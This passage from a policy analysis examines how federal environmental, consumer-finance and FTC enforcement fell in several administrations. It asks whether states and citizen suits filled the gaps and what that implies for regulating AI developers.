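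The patchwork argument is stronger for some kinds of law than for others. Rules on frontier safety apply to a few very large developers that can easily afford to comply with two or three similar state laws. Small companies are more likely to run into state rules on using AI in hiring, lending or housing. The FRONTIER Act would unify only the frontier rules, so it would do little for the start-ups that Trump's order invoked. A better justification for the Act is that a national system of audits and incident reports would cover every frontier developer, including those that no state has the staff to supervise.

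Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 dies with the current Congress, and its sponsors must start again in a Democratic-majority House. Democrats may prefer a federal floor, which would set minimum rules and let states go further. Trump could veto such a bill, and the administration's March framework asked for a single national standard instead. While that disagreement lasts, the federal government must rely on tools weaker than legislation, and states remain free to write AI laws and defend them in court. Some states will have new attorneys general, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to assess their exposure in those states before the new officials take office.

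## What happened when environmental enforcement fell

Pollution law offers the longest American record of federal enforcement falling while the statutes stayed in place. Enforcement by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), founded in 1970, has dropped sharply three times, in 1981–83, in 2017–20, and since January 2025. States and private groups could enforce much of the same law each time, so the record also gives some idea of how much of the lost federal enforcement they replace.

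An EPA case usually starts when an inspector visits a plant or checks its records. For a minor violation, the agency may only send a warning letter. For a more serious one, it can bring an administrative case, in which it imposes an order and a penalty itself, or refer the matter to the Justice Department, which sues in federal court. Referrals are only 5 to 8 percent of the cases EPA starts in a year, but they tend to produce the biggest penalties and the most expensive pollution controls. The combined number of administrative cases and referrals can therefore rise while serious enforcement collapses.

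### Anne Gorsuch's EPA, 1981–83

Ronald Reagan's first EPA administrator, Anne Gorsuch, took office in May 1981 and wanted a smaller agency that left more to the states. She cut the budget by about a fifth and broke up the enforcement office, moving its lawyers to other divisions. By EPA's count, the agency referred 210 civil cases to the Justice Department in fiscal 1980, 118 in 1981 and 112 in 1982. Companies noticed the change. In December 1981 a small New Mexico refiner, Thriftway, asked Gorsuch for relief from the limits on lead in gasoline, and its representatives came away understanding that EPA would not penalize the company for exceeding them.

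EPA's budget had grown through the 1970s, so this drop did not follow a long decline, and the cuts were part of the policy. Career staff slowed the drop for a while. In a 1988 article, the political scientist B. Dan Wood found that EPA's clean-air enforcement at times even moved against the administration's wishes, which Wood attributed to the agency's ample resources and its zeal for using them.

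Congress did more than anyone to end the decline in enforcement. The House held Gorsuch in contempt in December 1982 for withholding documents about the Superfund program, which cleans up toxic waste sites, and she resigned the following March. Reagan replaced her with William Ruckelshaus, EPA's first administrator, and referrals reached 251 in fiscal 1984. Enforcement recovered in little more than a year, probably because EPA still had much of its expertise and Congress was willing to pay for more.

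### The first Trump term, 2017–20

The next drop is harder to measure because enforcement had been shrinking long before Trump took office. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Resource Constraints, Leadership Decisions, and Workforce Culture Led to a Decline* (2021) is the best attempt to separate the causes. Between fiscal 2006 and 2018, Congress cut enforcement funding by 18 percent after inflation, from $650 million to $534 million, and the enforcement staff shrank by 21 percent. Over roughly the same years, concluded cases that required a company to do something about its pollution fell 58 percent, and those with a penalty fell 53 percent. More than two-thirds of the funding cut came by fiscal 2016, Barack Obama's last full year.

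Money does not explain the whole decline, though. The Justice Department filed 127 civil suits for EPA in the first year of Obama's second term and 86 in the first year of Trump's, according to Inside Climate News' *Under Trump, EPA’s Enforcement of Environmental Laws Collapses, Report Finds*. Suits fell by about a third between those two years, while enforcement funding fell only 6 percent. A change in what EPA's leaders wanted probably explains much of the rest.

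The auditors describe how those leaders changed enforcement without amending a statute. From 2017 they told regional offices to defer to the states, sometimes even when federal inspectors had found the violation. They made staff get more approvals before demanding information from a company, and required them to alert senior officials before referring a case to the Justice Department. Some staff took this to mean that they should demand information and refer cases less often. In a 2019 survey, only 28 percent of enforcement employees agreed that recent policies had improved the development of cases, down from 64 percent for the Obama years. Cynthia Giles, who ran enforcement under Obama, told the auditors that policies of this kind can seem benign to the public and still have profound effects.

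According to EPA's annual figures, inspections fell to about 10,600 in fiscal 2018, roughly half the 2012 number. Civil penalties fell to about $70 million, the lowest since EPA created its modern enforcement office in 1994. Penalties then quadrupled in fiscal 2019, but a single case against the carmaker Fiat Chrysler accounted for 73 percent of the new total, so one year's penalties are a poor measure of enforcement that year.

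Susan Bodine, Trump's head of enforcement at EPA, argued that these counts left out the agency's work helping companies comply without formal cases, and that a plant that stops polluting after a phone call is as clean as one that stops after a lawsuit. Her argument is reasonable, but EPA had no data to support it because it did not measure compliance. The EPA Office of Inspector General also doubted that help works well on its own. Companies weigh the savings from breaking the rules against the chance and cost of getting caught, and advice does not change that chance or cost.

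Enforcement did not rebound as it had in 1984. Reilly (2026) reports in *Watchdog* that the Justice Department filed 67 suits for EPA in Joe Biden's first year, fewer than in Trump's first year. The pandemic and the small number of cases Biden inherited must explain some of the difference. But EPA had also lost 675 enforcement positions since 2007, and managers told the auditors that junior staff could not replace the expertise of those who left.

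### The second Trump term, 2025–26

The third drop is by far the steepest. The Environmental Integrity Project's *Environmental Enforcement Plummets in the First Year of Trump's Second Term* reports 16 civil suits in the twelve months after the inauguration, 76 percent fewer than in Biden's first year and 81 percent fewer than in Trump's first year in 2017. Settlements fell to 40, from 112 under Biden. The watchdog group also found that almost 700 plants had "high priority" air violations on EPA's list, some almost three years old, and that only 12 percent of those plants had faced any enforcement action in the past year.

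The government abandoned some suits it had already filed. In March 2025 it dropped a case against Denka, a Louisiana synthetic rubber maker whose emissions EPA had called a cancer danger to people nearby. By this November the Justice Department's environment division was dropping cases more widely, after the administration had "gutted" it, in the words of the news summary in SEJ's *DOJ Environmental Unit Meant to Protect People Has Started Dropping Cases* (2026).

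By contrast, EPA (2026) describes its results as the strongest in years. It reports 2,127 civil cases concluded in fiscal 2025, the most in nine fiscal years, and nearly $1.16 billion in penalties, fines and other payments during the first year of Trump's second term. EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, said the days of "overzealous prosecution and partisan agendas" were over.

Both accounts can be accurate because they are based on different counts. EPA's total consists mostly of administrative cases, and the Environmental Integrity Project traced almost 40 percent of those settled by September to two provisions, on industrial risk-management plans and drinking-water standards. Concluded court cases, however, fell to their lowest number in at least a decade, according to EPA data cited in *Zeldin Wants You to Think His EPA Is Serious About Environmental Enforcement* by Earthjustice, an environmental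 law group that often sues the agency.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped* adds that 30 percent of fiscal 2025 had passed before Trump took office. This is the weaker objection, because EPA's figure for his first twelve months, more than 2,300 cases, is even higher. The stronger one is that concluded cases mostly reflect work done years earlier, so newly filed cases are a better measure of what officials want now. The penalty total has the same problem, since much of it probably comes from the truck maker Hino Motors, whose emissions-fraud settlement the Biden administration announced five days before it left office.

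EPA has one good argument for its priorities. Its enforcement chief said the agency puts special emphasis on stopping illegal imports partly because the federal government can do it better than the states can, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden*. This would be a sensible division of labour if the states were taking over the domestic cases.

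| | 1981–83 | 2017–20 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal court cases | 112 referrals in fiscal 1982, against 210 in fiscal 1980 | 86 suits in the first year, against 127 in 2013 | 16 suits in the first year, against 67 in 2021 and 86 in 2017 |
| Inspections | No count on the same basis | About 10,600 in fiscal 2018, roughly half the 2012 number | Nearly 12,000 in the first year, by EPA's count |
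| Penalties | No total on the same basis | About $70 million in fiscal 2018, the lowest since 1994 | $41 million in administrative penalties to September 2025, against $49 million in the same months of 2021 |
| Enforcement budget | Leaders cut it as part of the policy | Had been shrinking since 2010 | Roughly flat in 2025, while leaders cut staff |

Inspections held up in 2025, but lawsuits fell. EPA counts a half-day walk-through and an investigation of several weeks as one inspection each, so inspectors may have shifted to easier work without lowering the total. Budgets cannot explain such a large drop in lawsuits, because Congress kept EPA's funding roughly level for fiscal 2025. EPA's own leaders cut the workforce from 16,155 people in January 2025 to about 12,450 that summer.

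### Whether the states filled the gap

States were in a strong position to take over. Congress designed the main pollution statutes so that states would do most of the enforcing. EPA has delegated about 96 percent of the programs it can, according to the Environmental Council of the States, the association of state environmental agencies. State employees already carry out around nine in ten inspections.

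Missouri is the nearest thing to a test of whether a state will step in when federal enforcement falls. EPA stopped nearly all its enforcement there in 2017, and the state had every power it needed to take over. EPA handed over the work without checking whether anyone was doing it, and when the auditors asked Bodine in 2019 whether state inspections had risen as federal ones fell, she said she did not know.

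State agencies had been shrinking too. *The Thin Green Line*, a 2019 report from the Environmental Integrity Project, found that 40 states had cut environmental staff over the previous decade, eliminating about 4,400 jobs, or 14 percent. The federal government provides roughly a quarter of state environmental agencies' budgets. For fiscal 2026, Trump proposed eliminating most of the EPA grants that pay for state enforcement, about $1 billion a year. Congress kept most of the money, but the proposal would have weakened state agencies in the same year that EPA was leaving them more to do.

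Some states did step in. New Jersey, under a new governor, filed a group of pollution suits in August 2018 that included its first claims for damaged natural resources in about ten years. Its environmental commissioner, Catherine McCabe, a former EPA official, told the federal auditors that relying on the states made enforcement very uneven across the country. New Jersey had a governor who wanted the cases and lawyers who could bring them, but many states lacked one or the other.

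Academic studies of the handover from EPA to the states mostly point the same way, though none of them measures exactly what happens to state caseloads when federal ones fall:

- Hilary Sigman (2005) compared water quality at river monitoring stations before and after states took control of Clean Water Act permits. Quality was about 4 percent lower downstream of states that had control, at an estimated cost of $17 million a year to the people downstream. A state has less reason to police pollution that flows into its neighbour.
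- Katherine Grooms (2015) used the same kind of handover and found little average change in compliance. In states with a history of corruption, however, recorded violations fell sharply afterwards, which may mean that those states recorded fewer of them.
- David Konisky (2007) followed state enforcement from 1985 to 2000 and found that states do respond to what rival states do, but upward as well as downward. That is evidence against a simple race to the bottom.

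Deterrence research suggests why losing a few big cases matters. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) studied pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine cut violations statewide by about two-thirds in the following year, mainly because other mills took notice. If that is right, a state that never fines anyone loses much more than the cleanup at one plant, and a fairly small number of well-publicized state cases might provide much of the deterrence.

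In March 2020, EPA told companies that it would generally not seek penalties for missed monitoring and reporting caused by the pandemic. Claudia Persico and Kathryn Johnson (2021) found that air pollution then rose by more than a tenth in counties with many industrial sites, relative to counties with few. The estimate deserves some caution because the pandemic changed so much at once, and several states also relaxed their own rules. Still, it gives no sign that states compensated for the drop in federal enforcement.

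Federal and state enforcement may also strengthen each other. Ruckelshaus often said that states need a gorilla in the closet, meaning that a state official can bargain better with a polluter who fears a visit from EPA. Giles similarly predicted to the auditors that companies would push back harder against states once they stopped expecting federal help. On this view, a federal retreat weakens state enforcement even if nobody in Washington intends that.

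### How a citizen suit works

Congress did not want the pollution laws to depend on officials alone. When it wrote the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and other statutes, it let private people enforce them in court if the government failed to act, as SEJ's *Trump DOJ Bids To Block Public From Suing To Enforce Environmental Laws* (2026) recalls. A typical case goes like this:

1. A group finds a violation. Under the Clean Water Act this can be easy, because a plant with a permit must regularly report what it discharges, and anyone can compare the reports with the permit.
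2. The group sends a notice to the company, EPA and the state, describing the violation.
3. It then waits 60 days, which gives the company time to comply and the government time to act.
4. If EPA or the state has already started a court case and is "diligently prosecuting" it, the group cannot bring its own, although it can usually join a federal one. Some administrative penalty cases also block a suit for penalties under the Clean Water Act.
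5. Otherwise the group sues in federal court, where it must show standing. Under the Clean Water Act it must also allege that the violations are continuing, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987) that the act does not reach wholly past ones.
6. If the group wins, the judge can order the company to comply and to pay a penalty for each day of violation. The penalty goes to the U.S. Treasury, not to the group, but the judge can make the company pay the group's legal costs.

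The fees in the last step make the system possible, because without them a group would spend hundreds of thousands of dollars to win money for the government.

Private groups made little use of these provisions in the 1970s, but that changed under Anne Gorsuch. The Environmental Law Institute's 1984 study of citizen suits found that notices under the Clean Water Act rose from a handful in 1981 to more than a hundred in 1983. To replace the missing federal cases, the Natural Resources Defense Council and other groups sent people to read companies' discharge reports. These reports were usually enough to prove a violation, so the cases were cheap to win. This is the clearest example in this history of private enforcers quickly filling a federal gap.

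### Weak settlements and slow cases

The bar on duplicate suits lets a friendly government protect a polluter by suing it first. When the environmental group Friends of the Earth notified Laidlaw, a waste company in South Carolina, that it planned to sue, Laidlaw asked the state to sue instead. Laidlaw's own lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee, and the company settled for $100,000 on the last day before the group could sue. A judge ruled that the state's case did not block the citizen suit, and in 2000 the Supreme Court upheld the group's right to pursue penalties.

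Most weak settlements are less blatant, and judges generally presume the government is being diligent. In *Karr v. Hefner* (2007), a federal appeals court held that a prosecution does not have to be far-reaching or zealous to block a citizen suit. So a modest penalty and a vague promise to improve may be enough if a judge believes officials are trying to get the company to comply.

However, the government can block citizen suits this way only by filing cases of its own, so a federal retreat leaves citizens free to sue. With only 16 federal lawsuits and 40 settlements in a year, the bar can have stopped very few citizen suits.

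Private groups have won some large cases since 2017, but slowly. Environment Texas and the Sierra Club sued ExxonMobil in 2010 over thousands of illegal air releases from its complex in Baytown, Texas. A judge set the penalty at $14.25 million, and the case ended in 2025, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal. It continued through three changes of president, but people living near the complex waited fifteen years for it to be resolved.

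Citizen suits are also unevenly distributed. David Adelman and Jori Reilly-Diakun (2021) found them concentrated in a small number of states, often those that already had strong environmental groups and fairly strong programs. States with weak enforcement, where the suits are most needed, tend to have fewer of them.

### The Justice Department against citizen suits

One current case, against the AI company xAI, could decide whether this mechanism survives a hostile federal government. Since 2025 xAI has run gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its Colossus 2 data center across the state line in Memphis. The NAACP sued in April 2026, saying xAI had installed the turbines without the air permits that the Clean Air Act requires. By its count there were at least 27 turbines, enough to release about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. It is asking the court for pollution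 controls and for penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

In June the Justice Department sided with xAI, arguing that it can end a citizen suit whenever it chooses. King (2026) reports in *DOJ hits citizen enforcement as it retreats from pollution cases* that the department had never made this argument in court before. It extends the reasoning that prevailed in *Slaughter* the same month, holding that if enforcing federal law belongs to the president, private people cannot do it against his wishes. King adds that a win for the department would probably affect antitrust and civil rights laws with similar provisions, and that some Supreme Court justices might be receptive.

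The department has so far failed to get the case dismissed. On October 19 the district court ruled that the government may join the case but that nothing in the Clean Air Act lets it dismiss the case on its own. An appeals court had already refused to halt the proceedings, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a press release from the NAACP's lawyers. On October 30 Judge Debra Brown refused xAI's separate request to throw the case out, according to Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026). Brown reasoned that citizen plaintiffs sue in their own name over harm to themselves, so "they are not exercising the federal government’s executive power".

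That answer seems right as the law stands, since the Supreme Court has allowed citizen suits for decades. But the penalties go to the Treasury, not the plaintiffs, which makes a citizen suit look more like public enforcement than an ordinary damages claim does. A higher court could give that resemblance more weight.

Brown also addressed a defence that matters wherever state regulators are friendly to a company. Mississippi's environmental agency had told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines needed no permit because they were on trailers and would stay less than a year. The judge accepted that the agency had given fair notice of its view, but ruled that this view did not bind the court. A citizen suit can therefore survive when both the federal and state governments are indifferent, provided the statute sets a standard that a judge can apply without them.

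### California's vehicle waivers

California's car rules were far more vulnerable because they depended on federal permission. The Clean Air Act generally bars states from setting emission standards for new vehicles, but lets EPA waive the ban for California, which had smog rules before the federal government did. Other states may then copy California's standards. For more than fifty years, this let California push the national car market toward cleaner engines.

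Trump's first EPA withdrew part of a California waiver in 2019, and Biden's restored it in 2022. In 2025 Republicans in Congress used a more lasting method, the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel a recent agency rule by simple majority, without a filibuster in the Senate. EPA sent Congress three California waivers as if they were rules, including the one for the state's plan to end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate's parliamentarian both concluded that waivers are not rules under the Act. The Senate voted to cancel the waivers anyway, by 51 to 44 on the car waiver, and Trump signed all three measures on June 12, 2025.

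California and ten other states sued that day, but the measures still took effect. The Congressional Review Act forbids an agency to reissue a cancelled rule in "substantially the same" form unless Congress passes a new law. A future EPA that wants to restore the waivers will have to argue that this ban does not apply, so the waivers may stay cancelled under later administrations.

In 2023 the big truck makers signed an agreement with California to meet its standards whatever happened to the state's legal authority. After California lost its waivers, several of them sued to get out of it, and the Justice Department joined them. In October 2025 a federal judge barred California from enforcing the agreement while the case continued. The case is probably a reason to doubt that AI companies' voluntary commitments would outlast a change in federal policy.

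### Federal suits against state climate laws

The administration has also attacked state climate laws that never needed a waiver. In April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14260, which directed the attorney general to stop state laws that burden domestic energy production. Within a month the Justice Department had sued four states. Critics quoted in *DOJ’s Environmental Enforcement Arm Has Been Captured by Industry, Critics Say* (Drugmand, 2026) say the department's environment division was soon spending much of its effort against states instead of polluters.

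Two of the federal suits tried to stop Hawaii and Michigan from suing oil companies. Hawaii sued the companies the day after the federal government sued it. A judge dismissed the suit against Michigan as premature in January 2026. States can evidently still go to court while the federal government objects.

The other two suits challenge "climate superfund" laws in New York and Vermont, which charge fossil fuel companies for the cost of adapting to climate change. New York's would have collected $75 billion over 25 years. On August 31, 2026, Judge Brenda Sannes struck it down in a case brought by 22 Republican-led states and several industry groups. She reasoned that charging companies for worldwide emissions amounts to regulating them, which the Clean Air Act leaves to EPA, and that the law also intruded on foreign affairs (Drugmand, 2026, *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund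 Law*). The Justice Department had filed a statement and argued in support of the challengers, so here, as in Colorado, its most visible result came in a lawsuit that others had brought.

The department's own suits have produced less, at least as far as can be confirmed. *Climate Superfund Ruling Clarifies State Power* (Jones, 2026) reports a second ruling against New York on September 23, this time in the department's case. But the announcement it links to as support matches an August 31 department release about the Sannes ruling, reposted in *New York Judge Blocks State of New York’s Unconstitutional Climate Superfund Act* (CFW, 2026), so it is safer to treat the second ruling as unconfirmed. The Vermont suit was still pending at the end of August.

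Vermont still has reason to worry, because Sannes relied heavily on a 2021 decision by the federal appeals court that covers both New York and Vermont. That decision rejected New York City's claims against oil companies. Sannes's ruling could also make other states hesitate to pass such laws, according to Brown (2026), in *Judge blocks NY ‘climate Superfund’ law in closely watched case*. The Supreme Court may settle the broader question soon, since it has agreed to hear a dispute over whether Boulder County, Colorado, can sue oil companies for climate damage under state law. Dalban (2026), in *Federal Judge Strikes Down New York’s Climate Change Superfund Law*, calls it a landmark case.

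The states' one promising reply is that EPA may have weakened its claim to preempt state law. In February 2026 it repealed its finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health, which was the basis for its limits on those gases. The FCC weakened its own claim to preempt states when it repealed its net neutrality rules. But Sannes based the decision on the Clean Air Act, which EPA's repeal did not change.

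### What carries over to AI, and what does not

People who live near Colossus 2 can sue xAI over the exhaust from its turbines, but no federal statute gives them a similar power over the models xAI trains there. Pollution law works without officials largely because permits set numerical limits and there is regular data on whether companies stay within them, and most AI systems have neither. In 1983, a volunteer could find a violation in an afternoon by reading a plant's discharge reports. Someone who suspects that a chatbot maker skimped on safety testing has no permit to read and usually no test results, so they must first get a judge to order the company to hand over its records.

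An AI statute could create some of this. The audits and incident reports in the FRONTIER Act would be a start, if the public could see them and private people could sue over them. AI systems would still be harder to measure than smoke. Even air monitoring has gaps that polluters seem to exploit. Eric Zou (2021) found from satellite data that air is dirtier on days when government monitors are scheduled to be off. AI companies often design their own tests, which leaves them more room to exploit gaps.

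A second difference is that AI models are replaced much faster than refineries. A refinery that broke the law in 2010 was still operating in 2025, so a court could still make it pay a penalty and change how it ran. AI companies replace their models every few months, so even a two- or three-year lawsuit could end in an order about a model that nobody uses, though the company would still have to pay any penalty.

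States are in a stronger legal position on AI than on climate, at least for now. New York lost because the Clean Air Act already covered the subject, and California lost because its rules needed a waiver. No federal statute covers AI in that way or requires a waiver for state AI rules. If Congress passes an AI statute, the waiver history gives states reason to be wary of any clause that lets them keep stricter rules with a federal agency's approval, since a later Congress or administration can revoke that approval.

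The weakness of state environmental agencies may also matter less for AI, at least for the largest models. EPA and the states share responsibility for about 40 million regulated sites, so they could never inspect more than a small fraction, and a state that stopped enforcing the rules left its residents exposed. There are so few frontier developers that one attorney general's office with a few good engineers could watch all of them. But thousands of employers, landlords and lenders use AI tools, which is too many to watch closely, and people in a state that does not enforce its laws will depend on their own lawsuits or on the federal government.

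## What happened when privacy and consumer enforcement fell

Privacy and consumer cases resemble AI cases more than pollution cases do. Investigators mostly compare what a company promised its customers with what its product did, and the same statutes already cover many AI products. States also have a stronger position than in pollution cases, because every state has a UDAP law and needs no federal waiver to enforce it.

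### Congress repeals the broadband privacy rules

In October 2016 the FCC adopted rules requiring internet providers to get customers' consent before using or selling sensitive data such as browsing history and location. Republicans in Congress cancelled the rules the following spring, before the consent requirement took effect. They used the Congressional Review Act, as they later did against California's vehicle waivers, so the FCC cannot simply reissue the rules.

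Supporters of the repeal objected that the FCC held internet providers to a stricter standard than Google or Facebook, which collected at least as much data. They wanted the FTC to police all these companies in the same way. Their point about consistency was fair, but the FTC had no authority over broadband service at the time because the FCC had classified it as a telecommunications service. The FTC regained that authority only in June 2018, more than a year after the repeal.

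Lawmakers in more than twenty states introduced privacy bills for internet providers in 2017, and nearly all of them failed. The repeal explains Maine's law much better than California's, although both states are usually cited as examples of states that filled the gap.

Governor Janet Mills signed Maine's law in June 2019. It covers only internet providers and requires the same kind of consent as the FCC rules, so Maine probably would not have written it if the federal rules had survived. Provider trade groups sued, arguing among other things that Congress's repeal of those rules preempted the state law. A federal judge rejected their preemption claims in July 2020, and they dropped the case two years later. As in *Mozilla v. FCC*, removing a federal rule did not create a federal policy that could override state law. But the Maine law is vague about who enforces it, so its effect depends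 largely on providers choosing to comply.

California also began with a copy of the FCC rules, which Ed Chau, a state legislator, put into a bill, AB 375, in 2017. Internet providers, Google and Facebook lobbied against it, and it stalled that September. Meanwhile Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, was paying for a ballot measure on data privacy in general, an idea he traced to a conversation with a Google engineer some years earlier. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, over a political firm's use of Facebook data, helped the measure in early 2018.

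Once Mactaggart had enough signatures, legislators agreed to pass a privacy law if he withdrew the measure. They replaced the text of AB 375 with the new law and passed it on June 28, 2018, the last day he could withdraw. The California Consumer Privacy Act covers far more companies than the FCC rules did, but it generally lets people opt out of the sale of their data rather than requiring companies to ask first.

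The repeal therefore probably caused only one state law, passed two years later in Maine, which has about 1.3 million people. In California, it contributed little more than the bill number that legislators reused for a general privacy law. About twenty states have since passed general privacy laws, but they were responding to Congress's failure to pass one, which began well before 2017.

### The CFPB drops its cases

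The CFPB's retreat in 2025 was faster and is easier to measure. The bureau had 33 enforcement lawsuits open when Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, became its acting director that February. It dropped 19 of them, or 58 percent, according to *Consumer financial enforcement after six months of the Trump-era CFPB* (McCabe, Schick and colleagues, 2025) and the CFPB's *2025 Enforcement lookback*.

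*CFPB Enforcement Actions Dismissed or Terminated Under Trump's CFPB* (2026), a longer tally by the advocacy groups Protect Borrowers, Consumer Federation of America and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, lists 23 actions. It adds three court petitions to make lenders hand over documents and a suit against the Texas land developer Colony Ridge, which the bureau dropped in February 2026. Before 2025, the CFPB had dropped only one pending case in about 14 years, its former head of enforcement, Eric Halperin, said in WTOP's *Trump's CFPB Has Dropped More Than 20 Cases* (2025).

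Most of these dismissals were "with prejudice", which means the bureau can never bring the same case again, so companies don't have the usual worry that the next administration will revive it. By August 2025 the bureau had ended 16 matters this way, according to a count by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), cited in Kornfeld and Gehn's *The GAO Report on the CFPB Reorganization*.

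The CFPB said it now wants cases about real fraud with identifiable victims, avoids new legal theories, and does not want to duplicate the work of other federal or state regulators. Its officials also had some reason to scrutinize the cases they inherited, since the previous director filed eight lawsuits between the 2024 election and Trump's inauguration. The concern about duplication would be more convincing if the bureau were helping the states take over. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on December 1, 2026, found that the bureau had withdrawn from joint enforcement with states. It also found that the bureau plans to supervise companies less where a state has "ample authority" but has never defined the term.

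### How many cases the states revived

States carried on five of the 19 lawsuits, as far as the published tallies show, and in every case the state was New York.

| Case | New York's involvement | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Credit Acceptance (car loans) | Sued jointly with the CFPB in 2023 | New York continued alone |
| MoneyGram (money transfers) | Sued jointly with the CFPB in 2022 | Company paid $250,000 in June 2025 |
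| Acima (lease-to-own finance) | Filed its own suit in August 2024 | Still open in September 2025 |
| Capital One (savings accounts) | Sued in May 2025, after the CFPB left | Settled, with final court approval in April 2026 |
| Zelle (payments) | Sued in August 2025, after the CFPB left | Judge let most of the case proceed in July 2026 |

Only the last two are strictly revivals, meaning that a state sued because the federal lawsuit had ended. In the other three, New York was already in court and stayed there. But according to PYMNTS's *Is CFPB's Enforcement Pull-Back a 'Gift to Predatory Lenders'?*, a ruling in the Credit Acceptance case would cover only New Yorkers now that the CFPB has left it.

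#### Zelle

Zelle is a payment network that seven large banks own through Early Warning Services. The CFPB sued the company and three of the banks in December 2024, alleging that poor safeguards had let fraudsters take more than $870 million from customers over seven years. The CFPB dropped the case in March 2025. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Early Warning that August, and her office linked the suit to the CFPB's withdrawal after a "change in the federal administration", as Fortune (2025) reported.

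The federal dismissal did not bind New York, because the state was never part of that case and sued under its own laws on fraud and deceptive practices. Early Warning moved the case to federal court in September, and a federal judge sent it back in February 2026, according to Law360's *The People of The State of New York v. Early Warning Services* (2025). In July a state judge, Phaedra Perry-Bond, refused to dismiss most of it.

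James argues that Early Warning deceived people by calling Zelle safe while it knew about the fraud and held back available protections. She puts the losses at more than $1 billion. Perry-Bond accepted that this could be a valid claim against the network, not just the criminals who used it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *New York court refuses to dismiss Attorney General's sweeping fraud case* (2026) stresses that she has not decided whether the claim is true. Early Warning plans to appeal, and its spokesman told Stempel of Reuters that James was recycling claims that other courts had rejected. If the theory holds, it would also apply to an AI company that advertises safeguards it has not built.

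The state case is narrower than the federal one it replaced and does not name the three banks. James's first real win came 19 months after the federal complaint, even though her office is one of the best-staffed attorney general's offices in the country.

#### Capital One

Customers, the CFPB and New York all sued Capital One over the same problem. In 2019 the bank introduced a savings account that came to pay far more interest than its nearly identical older one, but it left existing customers in the old account. Customers filed seven class actions between July 2023 and March 2024. The CFPB sued on January 14, 2025, put the lost interest at more than $2 billion, and dropped the case six weeks later. New York sued in May.

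In June the bank and the class-action lawyers agreed on a $425 million settlement. Less than $300 million of that would have repaid past losses, and the bank could have kept paying the lower rate on old accounts. New York and 17 other states urged the court to reject the deal. In November Judge David Novak rejected it because customers would recover less than 10 percent of their losses and stay in low-paying accounts (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, 2026).

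The new deal puts the full $425 million toward past losses and makes the bank pay the same rate on both accounts. The California Attorney General's Office estimates in *Attorney General Bonta Helps Secure $425 Million Capital One Settlement* (2026) that the equal rate is worth another $530 million in future interest. The equal rate matters because about three-quarters of the affected customers were still in the old account (Quartz, 2026). The judge gave final approval in April (Mealey's, *Capital One's $425M Settlement Granted Final Approval In Consumer Fraud MDL*, 2026).

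The states deserve some of the credit, but private lawyers went to court 18 months before the CFPB did. Without them, New York would have started from nothing. The $425 million is only about a seventh of the nearly $3 billion that the California office says the bank saved.

### What nobody picked up

Halperin estimated that the dropped cases and cancelled settlements could leave more than $3 billion in consumer harm without any remedy. The CFPB's allegations against Capital One and Zelle total about $2.9 billion, so those two cases probably make up most of the estimate, and New York took up both.

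The public record shows no replacement by a state for most of the other 14 lawsuits. The CFPB had accused ACE Cash Express, a payday lender, of earning at least $240 million in extra fees by hiding free repayment plans from borrowers. It had accused Vanderbilt, a lender for manufactured homes, of making loans that it should have known families could not afford. The companies might have won, but no court will now decide these allegations. McCabe and colleagues found that at least three of the dropped cases, including the one against Capital One, overlapped with private class actions or with investigations by class-action lawyers.

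A case can end poorly even if one government agency stays in it. The CFPB and the Justice Department had accused the developer Colony Ridge of selling flood-prone land to Hispanic buyers on predatory terms. After the CFPB left the case, the Justice Department reached a settlement that gave the buyers no money but set aside funds for more law enforcement in the development. The judge sharply criticized the settlement, and the department then dropped the case and settled without the court's approval.

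States may find it harder to replace the cases that the CFPB never starts. New York's Zelle complaint used many of the facts that CFPB staff had spent years gathering for the federal complaint. GAO found that the bureau has started one enforcement case since changing its priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year before. The bureau also closed 83 percent of the examinations it had under way, so states will have fewer new federal complaints to draw on.

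Few states can do the investigating alone. According to Consumer Federation of America (2025), the CFPB had about 1,700 employees at the end of the Biden administration, and a spokesman for Illinois's financial regulator said his agency lacked the staff and money to replicate the CFPB. Nearly 40 percent of those CFPB employees had left by July 2026.

A coalition of attorneys general also won a ruling in September 2026 that the CFPB must remain lawfully funded (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded*, 2026). The ruling protects the bureau's ability to recover under a later president, though Congress had already cut the cap on its funding by nearly half in July 2025. It does not guarantee enforcement, because judges can rarely order officials to sue.

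### Undoing orders that companies had already accepted

A company that has signed a consent order might seem bound whatever happens in Washington. That depends mostly on who issued the order.

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant whose uses included writing product reviews. In September 2024 the FTC accused the company of giving customers the means to deceive people, because the tool could produce detailed reviews unrelated to the user's own experience. The resulting order banned Rytr from offering any AI service that generates reviews or testimonials. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, voted against the case.

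In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that the Rytr order was the first set aside. The commission voted 2–0 on December 22. Ferguson, by then the chair, and one other Republican were the only members of the five-seat commission, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025).

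The FTC can easily set aside its own orders, because the FTC Act lets it reopen a final order if it thinks the public interest requires it. It set aside its order against Rytr after finding that the original complaint had not described a violation of the law and that the order burdened innovation. Rytr agreed, so no one with a right to object opposed the change, and no judge reviewed the decision. A future commission that disagreed would have to build a new case.

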